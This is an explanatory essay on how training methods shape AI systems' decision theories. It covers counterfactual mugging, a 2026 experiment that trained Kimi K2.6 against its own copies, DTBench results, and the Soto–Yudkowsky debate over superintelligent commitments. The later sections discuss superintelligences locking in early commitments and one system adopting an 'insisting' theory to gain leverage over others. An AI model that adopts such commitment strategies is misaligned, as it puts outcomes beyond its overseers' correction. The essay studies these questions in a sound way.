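In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Suppose developers train a system on many rounds of counterfactual mugging. In half the rounds, the predictor asks the system for 100. In the other half, the system has nothing to decide and receives 1,000 if it would have paid when asked.

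Training can favour paying only if the reward in some episodes depends on what the system would do in others. In most training tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, the reward depends only on the answer the system gives. Training a system only on such tasks gives it no direct reason to pay a predictor.

Researchers can build environments that do have this feature. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that rewards an agent for ignoring its rewards. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on the same history with every past reward changed to zero. The agent gets +1 if it would have taken the same action and −1 otherwise, so its reward depends on what it would do after a history that never happened.

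Even in a suitable environment, much depends on the training method. If the system pays with probability p, its average reward per round is

½ × (−100p) + ½ × 1,000p = 450p,

which is highest when it always pays. But many training methods don't compare averages for different values of p. They credit each action with the reward from the episode in which the system took it. Paying then scores −100 and refusing scores 0. The 1,000 arrives in rounds where the system took no action, so it does nothing to reinforce paying. Training makes the system pay less often, and its average reward falls as a result.

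| How training assigns credit | Cost counted against paying | Gain counted for paying | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action gets the reward from its own episode | 50 | 0 | Refusing |
| The same, but the predictor's simulation of the system counts as part of the episode | 50 | 500 | Paying |
| Developers make many variants of the system and keep those with the best average | 50 | 500 | Paying |

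A digit of pi could replace the coin without changing any of this, as long as each round used a different digit. As in average decision theory, the system could know every digit, because only the share of odd digits affects which variant has the highest average. If every round used the same even digit, however, the variants that refused would have the highest average. Choosing the training episodes is therefore much like choosing a prior, though the person who does it may not notice.

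The beliefs of whoever grades the system matter too. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, where the overseer bases the score on expected utility. Such an agent is guided by both its own decision theory and the one its overseer uses to evaluate actions. By the same reasoning, an overseer who already knows that the coin landed heads would score paying at −100, while one who judged it using only what was known before the toss would score it at 450. The first overseer could train a system to refuse to pay without intending to teach it a decision theory.

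### What learners settle on

Researchers have studied simple learners in Newcomb's problem for some time. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that standard learning algorithms learned to choose the action with the highest expected payoff in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

This result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it foresees each choice, a learner gets 1,000,000 whenever it takes one box and 1,000 whenever it takes both, so it soon learns to take one. But suppose the predictor knows only the learner's policy, which is to take one box 99% of the time, and fills the box with probability 0.99. Then taking one box brings 990,000 on average and taking both brings 991,000, so the learner gradually learns to take both more often and ends up with about 1,000 a round.

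Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, analysed value-based learners in environments that can respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. They showed that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some environments the learner normally can't converge to one and so never settles. This could happen with the predictor that puts money in whichever box it expects the learner not to take, because the money moves as soon as the learner comes to prefer one box.

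*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) continues work on such learners using Kosoy's approach. It argues that agents following causal or evidential decision theory misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Training a language model against its copies

A 2026 experiment suggests that something similar can happen to language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. When the model cooperated, it lost 1 point and its copy gained 2, so each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected.

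For each of 32 prompts, the experimenters sampled 16 runs at a time and scored each run by its average payoff against the other 15. If half the runs cooperate, a cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07, while a defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training reinforced runs that beat the group's average, so it reinforced defection, even though each run would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. The experimenters scored each run with the other runs' choices held fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

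The training also changed the model's answers about decision theory. After 70 training steps, it named causal decision theory as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. The experimenters also tested it on the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a dataset on Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released in 2024. On 24 of these, the model switched from the answer that only evidential theory supports to the one that only causal theory supports, and on 2 it switched the other way.

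The experimenters designed the setup to produce this effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model directly on such games, and they note that further training might easily reverse the change. A commenter who generally prefers functional decision theory thought the theory should probably also recommend defecting here. That seems plausible, since the training rewarded a run only for doing better than its own copies. Still, the experiment shows that training on choices can shift a model's stated views on decision theory, which makes it harder to assume that developers can train a model without affecting those views.

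### Reasoning that training never scored

Training evaluates only the conclusions that a system reaches during training. Suppose that developers have trained a system to pay in wagers on distant digits of pi, none of which it had time to calculate. At least two rules fit everything it did and would have earned the same rewards: "pay when a predictor asks" and "pay unless you have worked out for yourself that you will gain nothing". With a calculator or more time to reason, the system can find the digit. If it then learns that it will gain nothing, only the first rule still requires it to pay.

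The developers could close this gap by including digits the system can calculate. But an essay or its own reasoning might later persuade the system that paying is irrational, and the training would not have covered that either. This is a form of Garrabrant's delegation argument, because the developers have to use training to govern a reasoner whose conclusions they can't anticipate. Unlike in his version, nobody has to write the instructions down. The system generalises from its training in some way, and the developers test it to find out how.

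A model's choice can depend on where its reasoning stops, as a transcript from the first step of Kimi's training shows. In the game, two vendors could each hold or slash their prices. Kimi first worked out that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did, and concluded that both would slash. It then considered that the other vendor was an identical copy, went back and forth several times, and chose to hold. If it had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have slashed. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but predicting this model's choice would require knowing how long it was going to reason.

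### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Some DTBench questions test whether a model can work out what causal or evidential decision theory recommends, and others ask what the model itself would do or believe. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 work found that models that scored better on the first kind, or on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In June 2025, a LessWrong user found that every model he tried took one box.

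*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the exercise in early 2026 and added the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. On a simple reading, evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the gene. The models took one box and chose to smoke. Functional decision theory recommends this combination, though many defenders of evidential decision theory say their theory does too.

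None of these questions requires an agent to be updateless. An updateful evidential agent also takes one box when the box is closed. Only a few DTBench questions separate updateful evidential choice from updateless choice, according to comments by its creators under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These include versions of counterfactual mugging and XOR Blackmail. Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory, setting aside some that also measured other things. Updateless theories give a different answer on only 2 of the remaining 17. That is too few to tell whether the model leans towards updatelessness, and DTBench's creators tentatively plan to add questions that measure it separately.

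Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied models' choices in games rather than their opinions. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. They also told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

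If a similarity of b means that the other player will join a switch to cooperation with probability b and otherwise defect, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is then better above 50%. The models responded very differently:

| Model | Behaviour as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Always defect at 0%; always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
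| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most (70% of the time) at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o, a model from 2024 | Mixes both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

Kundu and colleagues also varied how much Gemini reasoned, using four settings from no reasoning to high effort. Its behaviour stayed much the same, except that it switched from defecting to cooperating sharply at high effort and gradually at the low setting. More reasoning thus brought the model closer to the calculation above and did not stop it from cooperating. But unlike the case where a reasoner discovers that a digit is even, this game contained no fact the model could uncover that would make its earlier plan look like a pure loss.

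The models sometimes cooperated for poor reasons. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*. A model may appear to be reasoning about correlated decisions when it is only responding to the word "similar".

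### Stated theories and actual choices

Models' statements about decision theory do not reliably predict what they do. Before its training, Kimi never agreed, in 20 attempts, that cooperating with a copy of itself was irrational. Yet how often it cooperated depended on the prompt, and the experimenters chose their 32 prompts to cover a range of cooperation rates. After training, it agreed that cooperating was irrational in 18 of 20 attempts. But when the experimenters asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no all 20 times, often after concluding that cooperation is rational.

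The same experimenters report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player it believed to be 100% similar, and the other models in that study began cooperating at different levels of similarity. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models. But agreement on the name of a theory can't replace a measurement of behaviour, so it doesn't establish that advanced systems are converging.

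Neither Kundu and colleagues nor the Kimi experimenters tested a wager on a logical coin, and the published discussions of DTBench give no separate result for one. The evidence so far concerns how models treat correlated decisions, so it is very little help in predicting whether they would act on a plan that looked best before they did a calculation.

### Would superintelligent systems agree?

Soto puts the probability below 50% that most superintelligences will settle on the same high level of updatelessness, reason from about the same state of ignorance when dealing with agents they never meet, and easily reach good agreements with those they do meet. He wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* partly in response to people who expect sufficiently capable systems to solve the problem by being updateless and coordinating well.

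His wording leaves it unclear whether the figure applies to each claim or to all four together. If each claim had a probability of 80% and the claims were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 41%. In the comments, Soto said that good agreements between systems that do meet were perhaps among the likelier items on his list.

One of his reasons is that a system may have to choose its commitments soon after it starts running, when it knows no more game theory than people do now. A few commitments will look clearly good and a few clearly bad, and it will have to make a rough guess about the rest without thinking too much. Systems with different training or histories could guess differently.

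Soto also asks whether training or competition would favour updateless systems. He compares updateless choice to a risky bet on one's prior. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that favours them 60% of the time. Staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, but the gambler has less than a 1% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Kelly betting, which here means staking a fifth of one's wealth each time, never leads to ruin. Systems that commit aggressively might die out in the same way. But updateful systems might lose most of their resources to systems that exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might be largely an accident of how it came about.

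Soto reports that Yudkowsky takes the opposing view and expects superintelligences to be intelligent enough to avoid commitment races and agree on outcomes that couldn't be improved for everyone. A commenter suggested that they could do this if each system carried out its part of a joint plan when it was confident enough that the others would carry out theirs. The commenter added that choosing a decision theory is itself a strategic move. If Alice's theory always yields to someone who has committed to insisting, Bob does best by adopting a theory that insists and making this obvious. He has a reason to adopt a theory that cooperates if hers gives him the most when he cooperates.

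Soto accepts that such arrangements are possible, but he objects that each system must first think about the others, and some starting beliefs make this seem too dangerous. The disagreement is therefore largely about which beliefs advanced systems will start with. If a few companies train them on similar data, the systems may start with much in common, which would help Yudkowsky's case. Kundu and colleagues' varied results are some evidence against this, although the models they tested were far from superintelligent.

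The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. Soto thinks it highly likely that almost all thinking about other agents is mostly safe. He agreed with a commenter that no decision theory can remove the basic difficulties of games with several players, but added that practical measures might shrink the problem to almost nothing. For example, people could make sure that an early system learns about "safe Pareto improvements" before it makes any hasty commitments. Safe Pareto improvements are, roughly, changes to how a game is played that leave every player at least as well off.

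### Evidence that would help

A direct test would offer the same model Nesov's wager in several forms, explain the rules in advance, and vary only how the model learns that it is on the losing side.

| How the model learns that it has lost | Updateful | Updateless about observations only | Logically updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells it that the coin landed heads | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
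| It reads that the digit is even | Refuses | Depends on whether reading counts as observing | Pays |
| It calculates that the digit is even | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The experimenters could then change how long the model reasons. If more reasoning made the model pay less often in the third row but not in the first, the calculation would probably be responsible. If the model paid less often in both, it might just have found a general argument against paying. The experimenters would also need unfamiliar versions of the problem with points at stake, because a model that has read about counterfactual mugging may repeat the answer it has seen most often.

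Experimenters could also test the claim that training can act as policy choice. They could train two copies of a small model on identical rounds of the mugging, crediting actions episode by episode for the first copy and selecting whole variants by their average reward for the second. If the argument above is right, only the second copy would learn to pay.

The dispute between Soto and Yudkowsky could probably be tested usefully with a game of Chicken between systems from different developers, each able to commit itself before it has finished reasoning about the other. If clashes became rarer as both sides grew more capable, that would favour Yudkowsky. If extra ability helped a system only against weaker opponents, Soto's position would look stronger. Kundu and colleagues included Chicken among their games and found that similarity scores mattered mostly when they were low, but their players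 could not commit first. Results from present-day models may not hold for superintelligent ones, but they would still bear on Soto's main worry about commitments that systems make early, before they become much wiser than people.
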